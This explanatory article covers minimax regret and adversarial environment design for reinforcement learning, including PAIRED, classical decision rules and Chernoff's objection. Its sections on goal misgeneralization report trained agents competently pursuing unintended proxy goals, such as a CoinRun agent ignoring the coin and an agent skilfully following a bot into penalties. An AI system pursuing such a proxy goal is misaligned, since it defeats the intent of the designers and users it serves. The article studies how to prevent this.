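# Minimax regret and adversarial environment design for reinforcement learning agents

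## Reinforcement learning on many levels, and how agents learn the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Researchers usually train the program in simulation. In unsupervised environment design (UED), an algorithm picks new simulated situations for training in response to how the program is doing. In one family of UED methods, the algorithm is an adversary that searches for situations with high regret, meaning a wide gap between the best achievable result and the result the program gets. Training against this adversary pushes the program towards minimax regret, a rule that Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 for choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues proposed this kind of training in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised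 Environment Design* (2020). Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues argued in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) that it can stop a program from learning a goal that nobody intended.

### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. The example used throughout is one of the environments that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built. A mouse stands somewhere in a maze on a 13-by-13 grid, with cheese on another square. At each step, the agent sees the whole maze and moves the mouse up, down, left or right. The only reward is 1, for reaching the cheese. Each attempt, or episode, ends when the mouse gets the cheese or after 128 steps.

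The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions. Here it is a neural network that takes in the maze and puts out a probability for each of the four moves. Training adjusts the network so that moves which led to more reward become more likely. The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the total reward over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

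The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the shortest path to the cheese takes *d* steps, the best possible return is γ to the power *d* − 1. With γ at 0.99, the best possible return is about 0.91 for cheese ten steps away and about 0.75 for cheese thirty steps away, so a mouse that takes longer than necessary gets a lower return even if it reaches the cheese.

A level is one fully specified environment, which here means an arrangement of walls, a starting square for the mouse and a square for the cheese. The level space is the set of all levels the training system can choose from. Even in this toy problem, each of the 169 squares may or may not hold a wall, which allows around 7 × 10⁵⁰ wall patterns before counting the possible positions of the mouse and cheese. A training run can visit only a tiny fraction of these levels, so the policy has to generalize to the rest.

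The standard mathematical model of a single environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. To describe a whole family of environments at once, researchers leave some of the parameters blank and speak of an underspecified Markov decision process. In the notation of Abdel Sadek and colleagues:

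M = ⟨Θ, A, S, I, T⟩

Θ is the level space, and each θ in it is one level. A is the set of actions and S the set of states. I gives the starting state for a level, and T gives the probability of each next state for a given level, state and action. Fixing θ gives an ordinary Markov decision process, here a single maze. The reward function R is not part of the tuple, which makes it easy to compare how one policy would perform under two different goals in the same mazes. V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ under R, with R added as a superscript where it matters. The 2020 definition by Dennis and colleagues was somewhat more general. It covered agents that see only part of the state, and it let the free parameters change at every time step, as when the outside force on a simulated robot varies over time.

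### Random levels, and why rare ones hardly count

The usual way to train on a large level space is domain randomization. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) made the method known in robotics with *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a vision system only on simulated images with random, deliberately unrealistic textures, and it then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. They reasoned that if the simulated images vary enough, the real world will look like one more variation.

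Reinforcement learning on many levels repeats a loop in which a fixed generator draws a batch of levels at random, the agent plays them, and the algorithm updates the policy. The agent's performance does not affect which levels the generator draws. The loop maximizes the average return over the generator's distribution of levels.

An agent can do well on average and still fail on particular levels, as Dennis and colleagues pointed out. This is partly because random generators seldom produce structure. For example, blocks scattered over a grid rarely line up into the long walls of a real maze. But averaging is also a problem, even when the generator does produce the levels that matter.

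Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the generator puts the cheese in the top-left corner in 999 of every 1,000 mazes. One policy takes the mouse to the cheese by the shortest route, while a second takes it to the top-left corner by the shortest route, wherever the cheese is. The two behave identically in the 999 mazes. In the remaining maze, the second policy may earn nothing while the first earns at most 1, so their average returns differ by at most 0.001. More generally, if the cheese is somewhere else in a share α of the levels, the second policy's average return is at most α lower than the first's.

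Training gets close to the best policy but never reaches it exactly, and a shortfall of one part in a thousand is easily mistaken for noise. Training also rarely provides evidence against the second policy. If each update used 256 mazes, about three updates in four would include no maze with the cheese outside its corner. Which of the two policies the network learns then depends largely on which is easier to learn, and "go to the corner" may well be easier than "find the cheese".

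A designer who foresaw this could move the cheese around more, which is easy in a toy maze. But for a robot picking objects out of a bin in a real warehouse, an example Dennis and colleagues use, listing every arrangement that might matter could be impractical or impossible.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The mouse that heads for the corner is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. This unintended goal is called a proxy goal, and during training it requires nearly the same behaviour as the true goal. The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which appeared at ICML in 2022. The paper is old by the standards of the field, but later work still builds on its set-up.

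Their main experiment used CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward in the game. In every training level, the coin was at the far right end, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps and became good at them. For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random spot that the agent could still reach.

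The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level as before, dodging enemies and clearing obstacles. It still picked up the coin fairly often, because a coin at a random spot is often in the way, so Langosco and colleagues also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it by accident. The trained agent did only somewhat better. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may reflect only skill at staying alive.

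The agent might have learned to run to the wall rather than to the right, since either goal would have fitted the training levels equally well. To test this, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times that it reached the wall, the agent passed through and kept going right. Yet the critic, a part of the learning system that predicts future return, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. The critic had therefore learned a different proxy for the coin from the one that guided the agent's actions.

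Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They distinguished between agents dying or getting stuck and agents reaching the end without the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents much less likely to reach the end without it, and larger shares made this rarer still.

The remedy used only 2% of levels, but it depended on the researchers already knowing that the coin's position was the problem. They tried no smaller share above zero, so 2% may not be the minimum. The share needed also varies between environments. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues later ran domain randomization in three grid worlds, such revealing levels had to make up around 10% of the total in two of them and around 1% in the third.

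### What goal misgeneralization is not

An agent can also fail in a new situation because it can no longer act competently. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both kinds of failure in the same simulated agent. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it had trained alongside an expert bot that it could follow. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. The stuck agent usually ended with a reward of about 0 or 1, while the agent following the wrong bot ended far below zero. Safety researchers care about the difference largely because a capable agent with the wrong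 goal can do more damage than one that cannot act competently.

Shah and colleagues define an agent as having learned the wrong goal if it could do the intended task in the new setting, or could quickly learn to, but its behaviour fits some other task instead. Their definition leaves open whether anything inside the network represents that other task.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly written reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, gives the example of a chess program that earns reward for taking pieces. Such a program might learn to take pieces and lose the game while still scoring well on its reward. In CoinRun the reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by the agent's score on the reward as written, which is high after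 a reward mistake and low after goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent needed levels where running right did not lead to the coin, and rewriting the reward would not have helped it.

A few such situations may not be enough. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent received reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps and almost always had monsters present, so collecting shields was useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. In training, the agent had been rewarded for apples and never directly for shields, but this difference between the two goals had too little effect on the return. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include stretches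 without monsters, behaved as intended.

It is hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and some on two in succession, and found that shape tended to matter more than colour. With a single score per object for each agent, they could predict which of two objects that agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Goals learned in the first stage of training also tended to persist through the second. Wrong goals therefore have a structure that researchers are starting to be able to predict, but the conflicting results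 on colour and shape suggest that a designer should not rely on intuition about which wrong goal to guard against.

### Games between two players

If nobody can say beforehand which levels will expose a wrong goal, an automated search can look for them, and game theory supplies the terms for describing that search. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. In matching pennies, for example, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails; one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Anyone who always shows heads will soon lose to an opponent who notices, so the sensible strategy is to choose at random with equal odds. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes the pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proved that every game with finitely many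 players and options has at least one such equilibrium, provided that players may randomize. A game can have several, but Nash noted that in a two-player zero-sum game they all give the players the same expected payoffs.

In adversarial environment design, the agent chooses a policy and the adversary chooses levels, usually as a probability distribution over the level space. If the adversary always chose the same maze, the agent could memorize it. The designer supplies the level space and the reward. The training system must then choose levels, and keep adjusting that choice as the agent learns, so that the final policy performs well even on levels nobody thought to list.

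## Choosing the objective: average return, worst-case return or worst-case regret

The objective given to an adversary that picks training levels determines what sort of policy the agent learns. Nobody knows which levels the agent will meet after training, or how often. Around 1950, statisticians and economists studied such problems, known as decisions under ignorance, in which an option's outcome depends on facts with no known probabilities. Dennis and colleagues matched the main ways of choosing training levels to rules from that literature. Domain randomization corresponds to the principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. Training against an adversary that tries to lower the agent's return corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule. Their own algorithm, PAIRED, corresponds to Savage's minimax regret. They also proved that, under mild conditions, any rule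 for deciding under ignorance is equivalent to some way of choosing levels for each policy.

### Two policies and three mazes

Suppose a designer must choose between two policies for the mouse, "careful" and "habit", and the level space contains only three mazes. One maze is unsolvable because a wall cuts off the cheese, so every policy gets a return of zero there. The returns are made-up numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

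| Policy | Easy | Hard | Unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Habit | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Under the principle of insufficient reason, someone with no reason to think one case more likely than another treats them all as equally likely and picks the option with the highest average. Careful averages 4 and habit about 3.7, so the designer picks careful. In practice, though, the weights depend on how often the level generator produces each maze. If it produces the easy maze 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time, habit averages 9.1 and careful averages 6.

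Equal weights can give the same result. Suppose the level space held one hard maze and nine easy mazes that differed only in the position of one block. Averaging equally over the ten again gives 9.1 against 6. The result of applying the principle therefore depends on how finely someone divides the easy cases.

Wald's rule ignores weights and looks only at each policy's lowest return:

maximin policy = the π that maximizes min over θ of V(π; θ)

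Careful and habit both have a minimum return of 0, so maximin ranks them equally, along with a mouse that never moves. Without the unsolvable maze, maximin would favour careful, with a minimum of 6 against 1 for habit. An adversary that aims only to lower the return gains nothing by searching further once it finds the unsolvable maze, and the agent learns nothing there. In Dennis and colleagues' maze example, such an adversary makes the goal unreachable.

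Savage's rule compares each return with the best that any available policy could have achieved on the same level:

regret(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

minimax regret policy = the π that minimizes max over θ of regret(π; θ)

The best returns in the three mazes are 10, 6 and 0. Subtracting each policy's returns from these gives the regrets.

| Policy | Easy | Hard | Unsolvable | Worst regret |
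|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Habit | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Minimax regret picks careful, by 4 to 5. The unsolvable maze no longer matters, because nobody could have done better there.

The mouse can lower its worst-case regret further by choosing at random between the two policies, because careful and habit have regret in different mazes. If the mouse follows careful with probability *p*, its expected regret is 4*p* in the easy maze and 5(1 − *p*) in the hard one. The larger of the two is lowest when they are equal, at *p* = 5/9, where both are 20/9, or about 2.2. Randomizing would not help if the mouse were maximizing average return, since a weighted mean cannot exceed its largest term.

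The adversary's matching strategy is to present the easy maze with probability 5/9 and the hard one with probability 4/9. Against this strategy, careful, habit and every mixture of the two have an average regret of 20/9. The agent's and adversary's strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game in which the agent's regret is the adversary's payoff.

### The ladder that might be defective

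Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, the revised edition of a 1954 book) calls regret "loss". Savage avoided the word "regret" because he found it emotionally charged and thought it suggested that people always find out what they missed. Wald had stated his rule in terms of income, which corresponds to return here, but Savage thought Wald had more than hinted at the version based on loss. In the problems Wald regarded as typical, the best possible income was zero whatever the facts turned out to be, so loss was income with the sign reversed and the two rules agreed.

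Where the rules differ, Savage found maximin untenable because it can make evidence worthless. His example is a person with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one loses 1 unit whether or not the old one is defective. Using the old ladder loses 10 units if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. Under maximin, the person throws the ladder away, because the worst outcome is then −1 instead of −10. Suppose a free test gives the right verdict 95% of the time. Following the test gives an expected −1.45 if the ladder is defective, which is worse than −1, so under maximin the person still throws the ladder away, whatever the test shows.

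Under minimax regret, following the test is better than always throwing the ladder away. Always throwing it away has a worst-case regret of 2, when the ladder is sound. Following the test has an expected regret of 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.1 if it is sound.

The economist Charles Manski found the same contrast in choosing medical treatments. His *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* considers a planner who knows the success rate of an existing treatment and has trial data on a new one. As long as the new treatment might be worse, maximin keeps every patient on the existing one, however well the trial went. Minimax regret comes close to the usual practice of adopting whichever treatment has the higher observed success rate. Manski also quotes Savage, who called maximin "ultra-pessimistic" in a 1951 article.

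However, minimax regret can also lead a planner to ignore data. Manski cites a result by Jörg Stoye for trials in which patients differ on a continuous measurement, such as blood pressure. If the planner assumes no link between the outcomes of patients with different readings, the minimax-regret rule makes no use of the trial. Learning from examples requires assuming that similar cases behave similarly, and minimax regret does not include that assumption. In reinforcement learning, the assumption has to come from the neural network.

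### How a new option can reverse the choice

*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) lists conditions that a sensible rule might satisfy and compares the three rules against them. Each rule breaks a different condition. The paper was a RAND memorandum, later published as a book chapter in 1954.

One condition is that splitting a case into identical copies should change nothing. Insufficient reason breaks it, as the nine easy mazes showed.

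Another condition is that adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one case should not change the choice, because the decision does not affect that amount. Maximin violates this condition. If we leave out the unsolvable maze and give every mouse a bonus of 10 for being in the hard maze, whatever it does there, careful returns 6 and 16 and habit returns 10 and 11. The maximin choice then changes from careful to habit, although the regrets stay the same.

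Minimax regret violates the condition that adding an option should not change the ranking of the existing ones. Suppose we add a third policy, "sprinter", which returns 13, 0 and 0. It raises the best return in the easy maze from 10 to 13, which changes the regrets.

| Policy | Easy | Hard | Unsolvable | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Habit | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Sprinter | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

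The designer switches from the careful policy to the habit policy because of a third policy that the designer does not adopt. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this problem in 1954, and it is the main objection to minimax regret. Savage compared the designer to a shopper who switches from chicken to duck on learning that the shop also sells goose.

Randomizing does not remove the problem. With sprinter available, the best mixture follows careful with probability 6/13 and sprinter with probability 7/13, for a worst-case regret of about 3.2. It never follows habit, which had probability 4/9 before sprinter was added.

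Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show that under minimax regret, a new option can change the ranking of the old ones only if it is strictly better than all of them in at least one case. For example, a policy returning 9, 5 and 0 would have the lowest worst-case regret if added to the original table, but "careful" would still rank above "habit".

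Puppe and Schlag also show what someone has to give up to make a ranking completely independent of the menu. They assume some basic conditions, such as that relabelling the cases makes no difference, and that the ranges of possible payoffs in different cases overlap. Maximin is then the only rule under which adding options never changes the ranking of the existing ones, and the ranking stays the same when every option is mixed with the same fixed payoff. Minimax regret is the only rule under which an added option can change the ranking only if it is uniquely best in some case, and the ranking stays the same when every option is mixed with the same risk, even one that varies from case to case. No rule combines complete menu independence with stability under mixing with such varying risks, so someone who accepts the basic conditions and finds menu dependence intolerable is pushed towards maximin,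 even though it is indifferent to tests on ladders.

### Replies to Chernoff

Savage accepted Chernoff's example but denied that it was devastating. He knew of nobody who claimed that minimax regret selects the best option, and he called it "a sometimes practical rule of thumb" for situations where talk of the best option is impractical. If a rule ranks options consistently whatever other options are available, and also ignores cases in which two options have the same outcome, using it amounts in practice to assigning probabilities to the cases. Maximin avoids Chernoff's objection only by violating the second requirement. In the maze table, for example, maximin ranks careful and habit equally only because they do equally badly in the unsolvable maze.

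Savage also thought menu dependence was natural in group decisions. In his version for groups, each case in the table stands for a member with a different opinion, and the group tries to minimize the largest loss in any member's judgment. For example, a banquet committee about to settle on chicken might well compromise on duck after hearing that goose is available.

Later economists studied what preferences would lead someone to choose this way consistently. Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, derived a family of regret-based choice rules from axioms. These rules can reflect judgements about which cases are likelier, and they include a generalization of Savage's rule in which the decision-maker considers several probability distributions. Menu dependence occurs when adding an option changes how someone ranks the others. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret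 choice correspondences*, interpreted it as a sign that the person perceives ambiguity, meaning that they do not feel able to assign probabilities. Stoye's *Statistical Decisions under Ambiguity* (2011) gave axioms for minimax regret, maximin and the use of probabilities within a single framework, which makes it easier to see which properties each one lacks.

These results show that minimax regret has a coherent structure, but they give no reason to adopt it over a rule with different axioms. They also leave a practical concern, which is that losing an option the designer didn't choose can change the plan. With sprinter on offer, the designer chooses habit. If sprinter then becomes unavailable before training starts, the designer would switch to careful under the same rule. Hayashi's *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* examines how far choices driven by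 anticipated regret can stay consistent over time.

A reinforcement learning agent's menu is the set of policies considered achievable, and it normally stays fixed during a training run. It changes if the designer gives the mouse a new move, such as jumping over walls, or measures regret against a different benchmark. Menu dependence does no harm when a single policy is the best possible on every level. The mouse sees the whole maze, so a good enough network could take the shortest path to the cheese on every level. That policy would have no regret, and adding other policies that use the same moves to the menu would not change this. The choice between careful and habit is hard only because neither is best in both solvable mazes.

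This fits Savage's own view of his rule. He found it acceptable when the smallest achievable worst loss is small compared with the losses the alternatives might bring, and he thought this happens mostly when people can easily make observations before they act. When the worst loss stays large, the rule can be silly. For example, someone following it in the 1950s would toss a coin to decide whether to accept an even-money bet that American cars would have stopped using internal combustion engines by 1970.

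Even an estimate with a small worst-case loss can do much worse than an alternative in other cases. Savage repeats Hodges and Lehmann's example of estimating an unknown proportion from a sample. With a sample of 100,000, the minimax estimate beats the ordinary one by 0.64% if the true proportion is exactly one half. If the true proportion is 0.04 or more away from one half, the ordinary estimate does better, in some cases by a wide margin. Choosing by the worst case alone still favors the minimax estimate, because those other cases don't count.

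### When minimax regret guarantees success

Dennis and colleagues proved that minimax regret has an advantage over the other two rules on tasks where success and failure are clearly distinct. Their theorem has several conditions:

- Every achievable return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and every success is worth more than every failure.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure, S_min − F_max, is larger than the spread among successes and larger than the spread among failures.
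- Some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

Under these conditions, any policy that minimizes worst-case regret also succeeds on every level where success is possible.

The proof compares a policy that succeeds on every solvable level with one that fails on at least one of them. On a solvable level, the first policy's return and the best return both come from successes, so its regret is at most the spread among successes. On an unsolvable level, both come from failures, so its regret is at most the spread among failures. Both spreads are smaller than the gap, so its worst-case regret is too. On a solvable level where the second policy fails, the best return is at least S_min and the policy's own return is at most F_max, so its regret is at least the gap. The second policy therefore cannot have the smallest worst-case regret.

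Dennis and colleagues also gave examples in which the other rules choose poorly. In one, a policy returns 0 on both of two levels, while another returns 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin picks the first policy, which never succeeds, because its worst return is 0 rather than −1. In the other example, returns of 75 or more count as success. One policy returns 75 on all five levels, while each of five rivals returns 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each rival. The rivals average 80, so a designer who maximizes the average chooses a policy that fails on one level. Reweighting the levels does not help, because under any weighting at least one rival averages 80 or more.

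The proof also implies that any policy whose worst-case regret is below the gap succeeds on every solvable level. This is more useful in practice than a result about the exact minimum, which training never reaches. No similar guarantee holds for average return, as the example of the mouse that always heads for the corner showed.

In the maze table, if returns of 6 or more count as success and returns of 1 or less as failure, the gap between the two is 5. Successes span 4 points (6 to 10) and failures span 1 (0 to 1), so the theorem's conditions hold. Minimax regret picks careful, which solves both solvable mazes. Adding sprinter introduces a return of 13, which widens the span of successes to 7. This exceeds the gap, so the theorem no longer applies, and minimax regret picks habit, which fails in the hard maze. Menu dependence is therefore most dangerous when a new option makes success on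 some levels worth far more than before.

The theorem also doesn't cover randomized policies. The mixture of the careful and habit policies with the lowest worst-case regret has an average return of about 3.8 in the hard maze, which counts as neither a success nor a failure, although the mouse fails there four times in nine. A designer who wants the guarantee has to rule out such mixtures or have a policy that does well enough everywhere that mixing offers no benefit.

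Discounting can also violate the theorem's conditions. With γ at 0.99, cheese that the mouse reaches on the last permitted step is worth about 0.28, while cheese one step away is worth 1. Returns among successes therefore vary by about 0.72, but the gap between success and failure is only 0.28. Because the theorem doesn't apply in this environment, the case for minimax regret has to rest on the existence of a policy with almost no regret anywhere.

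### Regret in planning before environment design

Planning researchers used minimax regret before anyone trained a neural network against an adversary that chooses levels. They worked with uncertain Markov decision processes, in which the planner knows the states and actions but has only a set of possibilities for the costs or transition probabilities. Each possibility corresponds to a level. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) gives the example of medical treatment, where a model estimated from many patients may not describe how a particular patient will respond.

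Most earlier planners maximized return under the worst-case parameters (maximin), which often produced overly conservative policies. In a series of papers from 2009 to 2011, Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier instead used minimax regret for problems in which the planner is unsure of the reward function. They used it to guide questions about the user's preferences. The maximum regret of the current plan is the most that the planner could still lose by not knowing those preferences, so it helps show whether another question is worthwhile. Huan Xu and Shie Mannor also studied regret under uncertain rewards in 2009.

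Rigter and colleagues allowed both the costs and the transitions to be uncertain. Their main tool splits the regret of a whole episode into contributions from single steps:

reg(s, π) = Σₐ π(s, a) · [ gap(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · reg(s′, π) ]

Here π(s, a) is the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*, T gives the probability of each next state, and gap(s, a) is the return lost by taking *a* in *s* and acting optimally afterwards, compared with acting optimally from *s* onwards. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the mouse is in a corridor, ten steps from the cheese. If it takes one step away from the cheese and then walks straight to it, the trip takes twelve steps. The gap is 2 for the first step and 0 for the rest, so the total regret is 2.

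An algorithm can use this equation to compute minimax regret state by state, much as standard planning methods compute the lowest expected cost. The result is exact if the uncertainties are independent, meaning that the parameters at one state and action don't restrict those at another.

The uncertain parameters at different steps are often not independent. For example, some patients may respond badly to one drug and others to a second drug, but no patient responds badly to both. If an adversary can change the parameters at every step, it can combine these responses, and the planner will prepare for a patient who cannot exist. Finding an exact solution that accounts for these dependencies is intractable. Rigter and colleagues therefore made the adversary keep the same parameters for *n* steps at a time. A larger *n* makes the adversary more realistic but requires more computation. Their method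 outperformed existing ones on both synthetic and real-world problems.

These planners needed an explicit model with a manageable number of states. The maze environment has far too many levels for that, and Dennis and colleagues noted that such analytical methods do not scale to deep reinforcement learning. The planners also start from a given set of possibilities, whereas an adversary in UED has to search for the levels that matter.

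Rigter and colleagues point out that "regret" has another common meaning in reinforcement learning. It often refers to the total reward an agent misses during training, which measures how fast the agent learns. In minimax regret, it refers to the shortfall of one fixed policy in a single episode.

### When the lowest return matters more

Regret is the gap between a policy's return and the best return available in the same environment, so a policy can have low regret and still do badly in absolute terms. For example, a delivery drone might choose between two policies, "gentle" and "fast". In a storm, gentle returns −90 and fast returns −100. In calm weather, gentle returns 0 and fast returns 20. Gentle's worst regret is 20, in calm weather, and fast's is 10, in a storm. Minimax regret therefore picks fast, whereas maximin picks gentle because its worst return is higher.

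Fast is a reasonable choice if the rewards measure everything that matters, because a loss of 10 then counts the same in a storm as in calm weather. But if −90 means a broken drone and −100 means an injured bystander, the rewards understate the difference. The designer could correct them, but people often find it easier to name an outcome that must never happen than to assign it a number. Maximin suits that case, and also a designer who has to promise a regulator or customer a minimum level of performance. A bound on regret only limits how far the agent falls short of the best achievable result, which may itself be terrible.

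Maximin is useful only if the policy can affect the lowest return, so the designer must first remove unsolvable levels. It also works poorly when some levels are bad for every policy. Puppe and Schlag give the example of a firm whose profits are lower in a recession than in a boom, whatever it does. Under maximin, the firm would prepare only for the recession.

When every level has the same best possible return, as in Wald's typical problems, maximin and minimax regret select the same policies. If all the mouse's mazes were solvable and there were no discounting, the best return would be 1 on every level, so the maze with the lowest return would also have the highest regret. Maximin would then need less computation, because the adversary could measure the agent's return without estimating the best possible return.

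## Training an adversary to build levels

An adversary rewarded with regret needs an estimate of the best achievable return on each level it builds. Dennis and colleagues used the return of a second agent as that estimate. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three neural networks together. The adversary builds the levels, the protagonist is the agent the designer ultimately wants, and the antagonist is the second agent, which plays the same levels to provide the estimate.

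### One round of PAIRED

In Dennis and colleagues' experiments, the adversary built mazes one object at a time on a grid with 13 by 13 free squares. Its first action placed the agent, its second placed the goal, and each of the next 50 placed a block. Choosing an occupied square for a block did nothing, so a maze could have fewer than 50 blocks. The adversary's network also received a random input, which let it produce different mazes.

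The protagonist and antagonist each play the finished maze several times. The system then computes

estimated regret = antagonist's best return − protagonist's mean return

and gives this number to the adversary as its reward. Suppose the level is one of the mouse's mazes, γ is 0.99 and each agent gets four attempts. The returns below are made up, apart from the best possible ones.

| Maze | Shortest path | Antagonist's best | Protagonist's mean | Estimated regret |
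|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 steps | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Frontier | 30 steps | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Unsolvable | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the frontier maze, the antagonist finds the shortest path at least once, while the protagonist finds it in one attempt out of four and otherwise fails. This maze gives the adversary the highest reward. The adversary gets no reward for walling off the cheese, because the antagonist then fails too.

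As the protagonist learns the frontier maze, its mean return rises towards 0.75 and the adversary's reward there falls towards zero. To keep getting reward, the adversary has to find other mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Because returns are discounted, the easier of these mazes give more reward. For example, if the antagonist solves both a 20-step and a 30-step maze by the shortest path and the protagonist always fails, the estimated regret is 0.83 for the 20-step maze and 0.75 for the 30-step maze. Difficulty should therefore rise in small steps, and in the experiments the mazes did begin with short paths and few blocks and become more complex.

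In a maze without randomness, the optimal return is at least as high as any return the antagonist gets. The estimated regret therefore can't exceed the true regret, except through sampling noise in the protagonist's mean return, but it can be far lower. If the cheese is 40 steps away and neither agent ever reaches it, the protagonist's true regret is about 0.68 but the estimate is 0, the same as for an unsolvable maze.

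As first published, PAIRED trains the antagonist to widen the gap between the two agents' returns and the protagonist to narrow it. Neither agent controls the other's return, so each could equally train on its own, and *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes the method that way. Dennis and colleagues tried both versions. Agents trained on their own return learned to solve longer mazes, probably because the other agent's luck adds noise to the gap, although agents trained on the gap also did well on new mazes.

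### What the equilibrium result guarantees

Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist's policy minimizes worst-case regret if the three networks are in a Nash equilibrium and the antagonist and adversary cannot do better by changing their policies together.

The proof treats the antagonist and adversary as one player who picks a level and a policy to compare with the protagonist's. This player does best by choosing the level where the protagonist has the most regret and the best policy for that level. The gap between the two policies' returns is then the true regret. This reduces the three-way game to a two-player zero-sum game in which the protagonist's equilibrium strategy is minimax regret. If the task also meets the conditions of the success-and-failure theorem, the protagonist succeeds on every solvable level.

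To see why the second condition matters, suppose that some mazes have a locked door in front of the cheese and a key elsewhere. Neither agent has learned to use keys, and the adversary builds only mazes without doors, which both agents solve perfectly. If the adversary alone switches to locked mazes, both agents fail and its reward is still zero. If either agent alone learns to use keys, it gains nothing because the mazes have no doors. No player can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but the protagonist has high regret in every locked maze.

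Without the second condition, Dennis and colleagues proved only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so the gap can't be positive in equilibrium. No single level can have a positive gap either, because the adversary would switch to it. The guarantee is weak if the antagonist performs poorly.

Both results describe an equilibrium that training may never reach. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) points out that gradient-based training of several agents at once isn't guaranteed to converge and often doesn't.

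### The first maze experiments

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization and with an adversary whose reward was the negative of the protagonist's return. The agents saw only a 5-by-5 patch of the maze in front of them, so they needed memory to explore. After training, the agents attempted human-designed mazes without further learning. Each method had five independent training runs, and each trained agent attempted each test maze ten times.

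All three methods coped with simple test mazes. On the two hardest, Labyrinth and Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts on Labyrinth and 18% on Maze. Agents trained against the return-minimizing adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained with domain randomization solved neither maze.

In a second experiment, the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The researchers gradually raised the limit on these forces over the first 300 training iterations. Once the limit reached its maximum, the return-minimizing adversary drove the robot's return to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable.

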